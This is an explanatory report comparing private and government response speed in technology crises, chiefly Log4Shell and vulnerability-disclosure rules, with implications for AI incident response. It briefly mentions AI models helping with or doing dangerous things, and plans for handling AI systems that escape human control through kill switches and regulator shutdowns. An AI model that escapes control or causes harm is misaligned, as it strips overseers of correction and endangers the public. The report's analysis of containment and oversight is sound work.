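# Private-sector and government response speed in technology crises, and what it means for AI

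## What does it mean to respond faster in a technology crisis?

A technology crisis begins when software or an AI model that many people depend on fails in a way that does harm, or soon will. The failure may be a security flaw that attackers can exploit, like Log4Shell, which came to light in December 2021. It may also be a mistake, like the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. More recently, AI models have sometimes failed by helping people do dangerous things or by doing them themselves. Companies, volunteer programmers, cybersecurity agencies, regulators and courts all respond to these crises, at very different speeds.

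The common belief that companies act within hours while governments take weeks or years is partly true. But it often rests on comparing one party's fastest action with the other's slowest, so it matters which actions are being timed.

### Five stages

People who handle computer emergencies have long split the work into phases. In the standard American guide, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, group it under Detect, Respond and Recover. Comparing companies with governments takes a slightly finer cut, into five response stages:

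- Noticing: someone in a position to act realises that something is wrong.
- Deciding: whoever holds the authority settles on a course of action.
- Containing: responders stop the harm from spreading, before anyone has repaired its cause everywhere.
- Repairing, or remediation: the owners of the affected systems fix the fault on every one of them.
- Recovering: people restore whatever the harm, or the response to it, broke.

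Deciding needs its own stage because the person who sees the problem often cannot act on it. Nelson and colleagues point out that an organisation's leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service for themselves. Recovery has also become slower, according to their guide. When the previous edition came out in 2012, organisations usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

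Calling a crisis response "faster" is unclear unless the stage being measured is specified, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, gives the dates. After the second of two fatal crashes, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European regulator followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. The American ban ended in November 2020, once the regulator had specified the corrections that every aircraft needed. The authorities therefore contained the danger within days of the second crash, but the repair took twenty months. Measured from the first crash, in October 2018, containment took more than four months. All of these figures are correct, so someone could call the regulators quick or slow by choosing which one to cite.

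### When a response is in time

Total response time is the sum of the stages:

total = noticing + deciding + containing + repairing + recovering

A response is in time only if the whole response takes less than the warning lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of.

Some stages may not count toward response time. If nothing has broken yet, no recovery is needed. If containment reaches every exposed system and holds, repair is not urgent, and only the time spent noticing, deciding and containing counts. Teams may also work on several stages at once, which makes the total response time shorter than the sum of the stages.

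The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed the same idea as P > D + R, meaning that a barrier is good enough if the time it holds (P) is longer than detection (D) and reaction (R) take together. In his example, a jewellery shop's alarm and the police need a total of 121 seconds. With no barrier, robbers have that long to get out, but they fail if the window withstands hammering for more than 121 seconds. The shop can buy a stronger window or get the police there sooner.

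The time available to respond to software flaws has been shrinking. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report on computer break-ins, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average started a week before the release of the patch (the corrected code). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier figures of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and the software's maker may have had a private warning earlier. But for a customer who first hears of the flaw when the patch arrives, the warning lead time is often below zero. In those cases, even an immediate response can only limit the damage.

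A hypothetical example shows how the stages can happen at different times. A company sells booking software to clinics. Some clinics use it over the internet, on the company's servers, and another 10,000 run copies on their own machines. One Monday morning, a researcher emails the company about a flaw in the software.

| Stage | Clinics on the company's servers | 10,000 clinics with their own copies |
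|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Deciding | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Containing | Instant: the company switches the flawed feature off | Out of the company's reach |
| Repairing | 45 hours, behind the containment | 45 hours to write the patch; then, each week, half of the clinics still without it install it |
| Safe after | 3 hours | 2 days for the very quickest; 72 days for all but about ten |

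If attackers strike one day after the warning, the clinics on the company's servers have been safe for 21 hours, but all 10,000 of the others are still vulnerable. If the attackers wait until day 16, 2,500 clinics are still vulnerable. The company could truthfully announce that it had responded in three hours, but even if it cut that to three minutes, the long repair would still end around day 72.

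Now suppose that an agency steps in on day nine, when 5,000 clinics remain, and orders them to install the patch, and that half of the remaining clinics then comply every two days instead of every week. The number falls to about ten on day 27. Although the agency acted a week after the patch came out, its order cut 45 days from the total. Real orders may do much less. The example shows only that a party can be slower to contain a harm and still matter more to the repair, which takes most of the time.

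### What counts as a government response

"The government" covers at least five kinds of action, and they run on different clocks.

The lightest government response is advice, which an agency can publish the same day but nobody has to follow. An order to public bodies goes further. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue a binding operational directive, which its *Cybersecurity Governance* page defines as a "compulsory direction" to federal agencies, and it can issue emergency directives for urgent flaws. Orders and advice are often combined. For example, CISA's directive on cloud security bound federal civilian agencies, and CISA urged everyone else to take the same steps. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued directive 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them put off minor ones. The directive does not bind private hospitals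 or banks. A law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that it does not apply to federal contractors either, although agencies must review their contracts with them.

Governments have a separate power to give companies orders. Examples include the grounding of the 737 MAX and California's suspension of the driverless-taxi company Cruise in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their automatic steering. Perez describes the recall as a software update that Tesla sent to the cars over the air. In that case the government's order and the company's patch were the same event, so it makes no sense to ask which was quicker.

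Companies and governments also work together through court-approved operations. *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describes how the company pursued a hacking group with ties to a foreign state. Microsoft's investigators found the internet addresses the group was using, and a federal court appointed an official to speed up the company's requests. This let Microsoft disrupt a new address within 24 hours, and it took down 60 of them in 49 countries. Microsoft supplied the evidence and labour, but its authority to seize the addresses came from the state.

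New law is the slowest kind of response. A bill goes through committees, hearings, negotiations and votes, and economists call this delay the legislative lag. Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* contrasts it with the shorter lag of a central bank, where a single committee decides. The economist Milton Friedman had already divided government delay in much the same way as the five stages. In a passage that *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) reproduces, he separated the time between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and effect.

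Comparing the speed of a company's patch with the speed of a statute is unfair, because a patch fixes one fault while a statute creates a duty or a power that covers every later case. Once a statute exists, it can work fast. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it shows, who needs no court order. It is fairer to compare a patch with an emergency order. A company can ship a patch in an afternoon because it spent years building a security team and an update system. Those years are not counted in its response time, but they are the fair comparison for a statute.

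Government is still slow even after the comparison is corrected. Perez finds that courts and agencies issue stop orders mostly after the harm has occurred, and that they are least able to handle a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act.

### The claim and the reasons for it

This report tests the claim that private actors act first in a technology crisis, and that AI developers are therefore the first line of defence when a model turns out to be dangerous. "First line of defence" here means the party whose action first limits the harm, even if someone else finishes the repair.

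The claim about private actors predates the current worry over AI. In his 2017 speech, Smith described technology companies as the internet's "first responders". He also argued, in a panel discussion summarised in Microsoft's *A new battleground*, that technology providers "show up first" to help the victims of an attack. Another panellist replied that the responsibility was shared. For AI, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident response as "primarily led by the affected developer's technical, legal, and security teams", with outside experts and government agencies joining in serious cases. Microsoft and the Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have an interest in this view being accepted, but it may still be right.

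The usual argument that companies respond faster is that they built and run the failing system, so they know where to look. They can also see activity across the whole system. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may spot an attack before any single customer does, because it can compare events across all its customers. And companies can act without asking anyone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists steps an AI provider might take in an emergency, including cutting off access, restricting what AI agents may do and rolling back the model, which means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one known to be safe. Microsoft took the most drastic of these steps in 2016, when it took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of the bot's first racist posts.

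Government also has data that developers lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that the US government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", and lists classified intelligence first. A developer may see that someone is asking its model odd questions about a power grid, while only an intelligence agency knows who it is. Developers are also not the only ones who can shut down a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the firms that supply computing power can cut off the hardware a runaway model needs.

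Some proposals would divide the stages of a response between developers and governments. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have the developer detect an incident and report it to a government agency within 24 hours, after which the agency could coordinate containment. Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the work by severity in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. For accidents in which AI systems escape human control, his plan starts with automatic kill switches and isolated test environments, then moves to emergency shutdowns by regulators, and finally to shutdowns across several countries. A developer could carry out only the mildest of these measures alone.

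Even if private actors always moved first, the first to respond might be a cloud company, an online platform or the victim of an attack, rather than the firm that made the model. The first response may also not be enough. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) argues for defence in depth, which means never relying on a single layer of protection. It cites an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence, and three of its four safety mechanisms gave no protection. A single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

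### What cases can prove

The closest thing to a count of who stops harmful AI comes from Perez, who had two language models from rival companies classify reports in a public database of AI incidents. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, nobody and nothing halted the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 systems were stopped by private organisations such as developers (76), agency orders (58), courts (41), platforms or cloud providers (34) and automatic cut-offs inside the system (32). If the automatic cut-offs count as private, private parties made 142 of the stops and public authorities made 99, a much smaller gap than the common belief would suggest. The count doesn't include how long each stop took, so it can't show which side responds faster.

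The database is also biased, as Perez acknowledges, because a stop that quietly averts the harm is less likely to be recorded. This probably undercounts developers' responses the most, since a company that blocks a dangerous request in the first minute has little reason to tell a reporter. Famous crises are an even less random sample, because official inquiries examine cases in which something went badly wrong, not flaws that the maker found and fixed before anyone used them. These cases can show how the stages of a response diverged and which ones took the most time, but not how often companies respond faster than governments.

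The word "private" is also imprecise. Volunteers at a non-profit foundation maintained the software behind Log4Shell, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *December 2021 Log4j Event*, an official American review, described the open-source community as "thinly-resourced" and "volunteer-led". Such volunteers are private responders only in the sense that they do not work for the state. They cannot see their users' traffic or turn the software off remotely. They can publish a corrected version, but then they have to wait for others to install it.

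## Who moved first on Log4Shell, and how long did the repair take?

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, free software that Java programs use to keep a log of what they do and what goes wrong. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation. Few programmers want to write their own logging code, so Log4j ended up almost everywhere that Java runs. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported 28.6 million downloads in three months of 2021, just before the flaw came to light, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it.

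### A log entry that could take over a computer

In July 2013 the Log4j team accepted a feature, written by a community member, that let Log4j look up extra information while writing a log entry. If any text it logged, including text from strangers, contained a certain pattern of characters, Log4j treated the pattern as an instruction and fetched whatever it pointed to, even from another computer on the internet. The fetched data could include program code, which Java would then run.

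*The Log4j Incident* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical attack. The attacker visits a website and sends the pattern in the field where a browser normally gives its name and version. The pattern contains the address of a server the attacker controls. Many websites log this field, so the pattern reaches Log4j, which contacts the server and loads the small Java program it gets back. That program downloads malware and starts it. The attacker needs no password, and the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

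Finding the flaw on one's own computers was much harder than exploiting it. Apache doesn't know who uses its software, so it had no list of customers to warn. An organisation might have bought a product that included another developer's component, which in turn used Log4j, without being told. CISA's *ED 22-02* (2021) noted that even organisations with no Java programs on the internet could be exposed, because other software could pass the dangerous text to a Java system behind it. Software bills of materials, which list the components in a product, should in theory have helped. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that kept such lists, and none reported using them to find Log4j.

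The flaw entered Log4j's code in 2013. The Board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have caught it then, but the volunteers who maintained Log4j had no money for such a review. In 2016, two researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed how attackers could abuse the Java lookup service that Log4j relied on. It took more than eight years for anyone to notice the flaw, and the usual comparisons of response speed leave those years out.

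### The first month

An engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba emailed Apache about the flaw on the morning of 24 November 2021. The timeline below is the Board's, with the deadlines from CISA's directive added.

| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Alibaba's engineer reports the flaw to Apache | 0 |
| 5 December | Apache adds a fix to its public source code | 11 |
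| 6 December | Apache posts a release candidate, a near-final version for testing | 12 |
| 9 December | Public discussion of the flaw begins | 15 |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix, version 2.15.0; CISA urges everyone to install it | 16 |
| 13 December | CISA publishes a list of affected products | 19 |
| 17 December | CISA issues Emergency Directive 22-02 | 23 |
| 23 December | Federal agencies' deadline to act | 29 |
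| 28 December | Federal agencies' deadline to report | 34 |

Apache released the official fix 16 days after the private report and one day after public discussion began. Its volunteers had planned a later release but brought it forward when the news got out.

News of the flaw may have got out through Apache's own work. Apache develops its software in public, so from 6 December anyone could download the release candidate containing the fix and compare it with the old version, though there was still no official advisory to warn users. On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat and analysed the release candidate. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw in the release candidate, but could not confirm this. BoundaryX did not answer the Board's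 questions.

Alibaba's engineer told Apache about the post at 14:06 UTC. Around nine hours later, Hiesgen and colleagues recorded the first scan for vulnerable computers at their American sensors, from a source already known to be malicious. Apache released a fix the next day. Users had no lead time, because attackers were already looking for them when the fix became available. Security companies later found traces of the exploit from 1 December, but these looked like tests of the engineer's demonstration. The Board searched classified and commercial data and found no other confirmed use before 9 December.

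The government was barely slower than industry to warn the public. CISA issued its first statement on the day the fix came out, and could hardly have done so sooner, since it advised people to install the fix or apply Apache's workarounds. Germany's cybersecurity agency and the head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency also issued warnings that day. The data company Splunk had published advice on detecting attacks a day earlier. Many of the people the Board interviewed, in both government and industry, had heard the news on Twitter.

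CISA took longer to give detailed orders. It issued Emergency Directive 22-02 seven days after the fix, giving federal civilian agencies until 5 pm on 23 December to list every system that accepted data from the internet and check it against CISA's list of affected products. They then had to patch the affected software, apply an approved stopgap or take the software off the network. They also had to assume that intruders had already got in, and look for them. The directive's text allowed six days, although the Board's report describes the deadline as two weeks. The deadline fell 13 days after the fix.

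Even the seven-day gap understates CISA's speed. On 10 December it added Log4Shell to its catalogue of exploited flaws, which required federal agencies to patch it by 24 December, according to Vumetric's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Log4Shell by December 24th* (2021). The later emergency directive moved that deadline forward by one day for the most exposed systems. It mainly added instructions on which systems to fix first and what to do where no patch existed yet.

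### Who contained the attacks

After Apache published its fix, many organisations still had to wait for suppliers to build the new version into their products. In the meantime, some deleted the file within Log4j that contained the dangerous feature. Others blocked their servers from contacting unknown machines, to keep them from downloading the attacker's program, or took affected systems offline.

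A popular stopgap was the web application firewall, a filter in front of a website that blocks suspicious requests. Google published a ready-made rule for its cloud customers on 11 December, one day after the fix. Such a filter can protect a website even before its owner has found Log4j on it. Apache's volunteers and the companies that sell filters and security software therefore provided the first defence.

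However, attackers learned to get past the filters by breaking up the telltale pattern with extra characters that Log4j would ignore. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) found the undisguised pattern in about 72% of the attack messages it recorded in late 2021 and early 2022, and that share fell steadily over the following years. The Board also found that later guidance replaced some of the early stopgaps, so organisations had to redo the work.

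Governments contributed most by collecting information that no single company had. CISA had recently set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a standing group in which technology and security companies share information with government agencies. During the Log4Shell response it opened Slack channels, including one where companies exchanged signs of attack and another for its government partners. JCDC members gave CISA 17 threat analyses days before publication. Some of the material they shared never became public, but CISA could still use it in its guidance.

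Several participants told the Board that the JCDC had helped a great deal, but this evidence is weak. CISA itself supplied the count of 17 analyses, its director had commissioned the review, and nobody measured how many attacks the shared information stopped.

A public list of affected products filled an obvious gap, because Apache had no customer list and each supplier knew only its own products. CISA published the list on 13 December with help from the Dutch cybersecurity centre and the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont, and many other researchers then added to it. The security company Qualys (2022) later counted 1,495 vulnerable products reported by government agencies, and found 1,065 of them in use among its own customers. The list is hard to classify as a government or private response, because a government agency hosted it but much of the information came from outside the agency.

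Israel's National Cyber Directorate combined scans for the flaw, an inventory of computer systems, and data from internet providers, and it assigned dedicated staff to critical infrastructure. It saw about three million attempts to exploit Log4j, and told the Board that it closed the hole relatively quickly because it had the right people in place. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had changed its procedures after serious flaws in Microsoft's email software earlier in 2021. It used a new scoring system to decide how much of the government needed to respond, sent a kit with repair instructions and advice for company boards, and held a live question-and-answer session. Both accounts come from the agencies themselves, and neither includes repair times to compare with the United States.

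The speed of the response also caused problems. Companies, agencies, journalists and individual researchers published so much advice that defenders struggled to tell which to follow. CISA shared some material it had not checked and told readers to verify it themselves. Well-meaning researchers also scanned the internet for vulnerable machines, and many organisations could not distinguish these scans from attacks. One security company attributed many of the early attack attempts to known security firms and researchers.

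### Patching the patch

Anyone who installed Apache's fix on 10 December had to start again within days. Other researchers had begun to examine Log4j closely, and they found more flaws in it:

- On 14 December, Apache disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run their own code, and fixed it in version 2.16.0.
- On 18 December came a flaw that let attackers crash a program, fixed in version 2.17.0.
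- On 28 December came a flaw that attackers could exploit if they were able to change Log4j's settings, fixed in version 2.17.1.

Apache released four versions of Log4j in 18 days. The third came out one day after CISA's emergency directive and five days before the directive's deadline. Hiesgen and colleagues judge that none of the later flaws was as critical as the first, so an organisation that stopped at 2.15.0 had still removed the worst danger. But the first repair was incomplete, so organisations that responded quickly had to patch again over the holidays, and the Board heard complaints of "patching fatigue". Each new version also needed testing, since an update to a logging component can break the program around it.

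### How long the repair took

Apache finished its part of the repair by the end of December 2021, but everyone else's has continued since. Several security companies have tried to measure that remaining work. They all sell products for finding or fixing such flaws, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Their samples also differ, so it is unwise to combine their figures into a single curve.

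The earliest numbers come from Wiz's *Log4Shell 10 days later* (2021). Wiz, a cloud security company, and the consultancy EY examined the cloud environments of more than 200 companies. The average organisation had patched 30% of its vulnerable cloud systems six days after the disclosure and 45% after ten. Financial firms averaged 50% and manufacturers 34%. Day six was 16 December, so the average organisation in this sample still had about 70% of its vulnerable systems unpatched when CISA issued its emergency directive. The number of systems helps explain the delay. About 5.7% of an average organisation's cloud systems were vulnerable, including some machines that nobody had touched for years. At that rate, a company with 20,000 systems had to find and repair 1,140.

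Censys, which scans the public internet, followed the problem for longer. Censys' *‘Tis the Season* covers hosts running any of five products whose version is visible from outside. The number that appeared vulnerable fell by 34% between December 2021 and January 2022, and by 78% over the full year. More than 23,000 were left, which implies a starting figure of roughly 105,000. After the first month, the monthly decline slowed to an average of about 10%. At the first month's pace, fewer than 1% of the original hosts would have remained vulnerable after a year, instead of 22%. The scan covered only these five products, and only from outside, so it provides little evidence about software deep inside company networks.

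Qualys could look inside those networks because its customers install its scanning software on their own machines. It scanned more than 150 million devices and other assets and found over three million vulnerable copies of Log4j. Customers took 17 days on average to repair a copy after detecting it, or 12 days if attackers could exploit the system remotely. Yet 30% of the copies were still vulnerable more than two months later. The average probably covers only completed repairs, which would explain how both figures can be true. It also excludes the time before detection, and detections jumped by 20% when staff returned after New Year. The 30% figure doesn't account for temporary protections, so some of those systems may have been safe from attack. But more than half of the installed applications containing Log4j were no longer supported, so their makers would probably never issue a patch.

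One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, about a year of full-time work for 16 people. Efforts like this delayed other important tasks, including the repair of other flaws, so a fast response to one crisis can slow the response to the next.

In July 2022 the Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The prediction has held so far. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing software components, tracks downloads from the main public library of Java components. According to Sonatype research reported by SC Media, 40% of Log4j downloads were vulnerable in 2022 and 13% in 2024. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) found 13% again in 2025, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads, so the improvement seems to have stalled. National figures for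 2025 range from 8% in France and Brazil to 28% in China and 29% in India.

Downloads are a poor guide to how many vulnerable copies are running, though. Automated systems may fetch the same component every time they rebuild a program, and a copy that someone installed in 2020 and forgot doesn't appear at all. SC Media's article mistakenly treats the 13% as a share of installations. Two other companies looked at applications instead. Contrast Security found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications in late 2024, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. ITPro's earlier article, *Log4j*, reported a 2023 study by Veracode of 38,278 applications that used Log4j. Only 2.8%, or around 1,070, had the original Log4Shell flaw. The article's headline says that nearly 4,000 organisations were still vulnerable, but that is the number using any of the versions studied,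 including some that are safe from Log4Shell.

The true share of vulnerable applications is therefore uncertain, because estimates depend heavily on which flaws and which customers a company counts. But Veracode still found vulnerable applications about two years after a free fix became available, and Contrast Security found them after about three. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, listed Log4j in its review of 2025 among the ageing components embedded in applications that expose their owners to attack.

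### Why the damage seemed smaller than feared

Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit Log4j. By July 2022 the Board had learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it had expected to find serious damage because so many systems were unpatched. It also found that exploitation had generally been lower than many experts had predicted.

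The fast response probably contributed to this, but the timing doesn't fit the simple explanation that systems were patched before attackers reached them. In Hiesgen and colleagues' data, malicious scanning peaked between 18 and 20 December. On 20 December, the average organisation in Wiz's sample had patched less than half of its vulnerable systems, so if the rest were protected at the peak, it was by something other than the patch.

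Stopgap filters may have prevented much of the damage, which would count as a success for speed, but none of the patching studies measured their effect. Other possible reasons for the limited damage have little to do with how fast anyone responded. Only 7% of the vulnerable systems in Wiz's sample were directly exposed to the internet, although attackers could sometimes reach the others through an exposed system. Attackers also had to put their text in a field that the targeted program logged. Throughout 2022 they were still trying many fields, and the most common one accounted for just 14% of attempts, which suggests that no single field worked everywhere.

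Exploitation may also have been higher than it looked. The Board found no authoritative source of data on break-ins through Log4j. Many organisations kept no record of whether an intruder had used it, and most of those that did know were not required to report it. Still, exploitation in December alone was enough to put Log4Shell on CISA's list of the most routinely exploited flaws of 2021, and one security company investigated several ransomware attacks through Log4j between January and March 2022. Finding out how much speed mattered would require comparing break-ins at organisations that patched early with those at similar organisations that patched late. The studies described here measured either patching or attempted attacks, but none linked the two.

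Attempts to exploit Log4Shell have continued. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 unused internet addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025. Genuine visitors have no reason to contact an unused address, so nearly all the traffic it receives is scanning or attacks. Their system answered each connection just long enough to record what the sender wanted to deliver. It logged 704,407 connections carrying Log4Shell attacks, and about 93% of the messages were attempts to run commands or download malware. The busiest year was 2023, well after the emergency had ended.

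That peak is a weaker guide to the number of attackers than it seems, because a few persistent scanners can generate most of the traffic. Six addresses in Poland sent 95% of the attack traffic in 2023, and more than half of all the attack traffic the study recorded in almost four years. In 2025, a single network sent over 97% of the year's total. The monitored addresses host no real services, so the study can't show how often attacks succeed elsewhere.

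Some Log4Shell attacks still succeed. *Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October 2026 that an intruder had used the five-year-old flaw to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents, though investigators had found no sign of a mass download. A month later, *BO Team Used Log4Shell to Breach a Russian Developer* (Reyes, 2026) relayed findings by the security company Kaspersky that a group called BO Team had broken into a Russian software developer through Log4Shell on an unpatched server-management system. The group reached the machine that the developer used to sign its software. Customers rely on those signatures to confirm that an update is genuine.

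## How does coordinated vulnerability disclosure work, and what changes when states set its rules?

Log4Shell became public a day before Apache released its fix. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is meant to prevent that. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and publishes it after an agreed time. Researchers and software makers developed the practice and mostly follow it by custom. China and the European Union have since passed rules that bring the state in early. In late 2026, two large disclosures, both involving AI, strained the practice.

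### From private report to publication

The programming language PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, is a good example of the process. A small group of volunteers and paid developers handles its security. A member of that group, Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes much of the routine:

- Private report: the finder fills in a confidential form. The best reports include the shortest script that triggers the fault and explain what an attacker would gain.
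- Triage: a team member tries to reproduce the fault and decides whether it is a security flaw at all. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) accepts "Works as designed" as an answer, for example when an attacker would already need powers that the software trusts.
- Embargo: everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret.
- Fix: developers write and test the corrected code.
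- Identifier: the flaw gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same flaw by the same name.
- Publication: the project releases the fix together with an advisory.

The embargo gives the maker time to notice the flaw, decide what to do and write the patch before the public hears about it. But publishing the fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, as it may have with Log4j, so even if the embargo went well, users must race from that day to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

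Triage has become a bottleneck. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, the PHP team published 15 CVE numbers and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, harmless or impossible to reproduce. That is about seven closed reports for every CVE number published. AI tools have made reports much easier to write, according to Daubois, but a false one takes as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision. PHP has issued its own CVE numbers since 2019, while projects that depend on GitHub for theirs can wait weeks.

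### Why finders set a deadline

If an embargo has no end date, the maker can put off the repair indefinitely, and it has a reason to, because it pays for the repair while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem economically and finds that makers typically release patches later than would be best for society. Whoever controls publication can hurry them by shortening the embargo.

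The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between the people who find flaws and the makers of the software, publishes flaws after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. It can move the date in unusual circumstances, such as when attacks have begun. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, allows 90 days, with up to 14 more if a patch is nearly ready, but only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. When a maker patches in time, Project Zero withholds the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch.

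In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the maker, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no details of the flaw. This lets makers of other products that contain the software prepare for a fix, which they often adopt late. Attackers also learn which product has an unpatched flaw, and this becomes more useful to them as AI makes flaws easier to find.

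The best evidence that publishing a flaw makes software makers patch it sooner is old. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security site SecurityFocus to compare how quickly makers patched public and secret flaws. At any given moment, publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release its patch. For a maker with a 1% chance of finishing on any given day, that would cut the median wait from 69 days to about 28.

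The researchers could not choose at random which flaws became public, and a flaw that leaks may differ from one that stays secret. They also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mainly through the threat of publication. Project Zero's own figures suggest that the threat works too. Makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw overran its deadline in 2021. But Project Zero had no comparison group of makers without a deadline, and some makers may have been getting faster anyway.

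In 2024, a PHP developer saw the first signs of a serious memory fault while fixing a problem found by an outside audit, which the German government's Sovereign Tech Agency had funded. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't choose a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

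Outside researchers reported the same fault in August 2026, and the team then released a fix in ten weeks. Outside pressure may have sped up the fix, but the researchers also proved that attackers could use the fault to take over a server, which nobody had managed to show in 2024, and the team had more staff by 2026.

### When the state must be told

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules generally forbid publishing a flaw before a fix exists. They also forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

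These rules came into force less than three months before Alibaba's engineer told Apache about Log4Shell. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the reports but found no public official explanation. The Chinese government sent the Board a statement about Log4j but did not answer its question about a sanction. It is unclear whether Alibaba broke the rule, because the two-day deadline applies to makers. Alibaba did not make Log4j, although its own products may have contained it.

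If Alibaba had reported the flaw within two days, the ministry would have known about it by 26 November, two weeks before Apache released a fix. The Board was concerned that the law might give the Chinese government such early access to serious flaws. It also feared that the reported punishment would deter other researchers from reporting flaws to software makers first.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a shorter deadline but applies to fewer flaws. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

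| Rule | Who hears about the flaw | When |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | The maker, then the public | Public after 45 days |
| Project Zero | The maker, then the public | Public after 90 days, or 7 if attacks have begun |
| China's 2021 rules | The ministry | 2 days after the maker learns of the flaw |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A national response team and ENISA | 24 hours after the maker learns of active exploitation |

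There are good defensive reasons to tell a government early. It can check its own networks, prepare advice for hospitals and power companies, warn allies, and look for signs of attack in intelligence that no software maker has. A volunteer project that tried to warn every important user privately would first have to find them, and would probably cause a leak.

State control of disclosure is a worry because governments also break into computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly kept a flaw in Windows and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. After thieves stole the tool, Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Later that year the United States published its procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it,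 but most individual decisions remain secret.

Evidence that China exploits the reports it receives is circumstantial. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws had increased in the first full year of the reporting rule, and that the rule was a likely reason. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular flaw reached the hackers through the ministry.

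Dozens of security experts raised a similar objection to the EU's plans in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that many agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which governments could misuse and criminals could steal. The final law lets a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in exceptional cases, but the law's narrow trigger for reporting probably protects users more. A European report is due only once at least one attacker has the flaw, so the flaw is no longer fully secret, whereas a Chinese report may concern a flaw that no attacker knows about.

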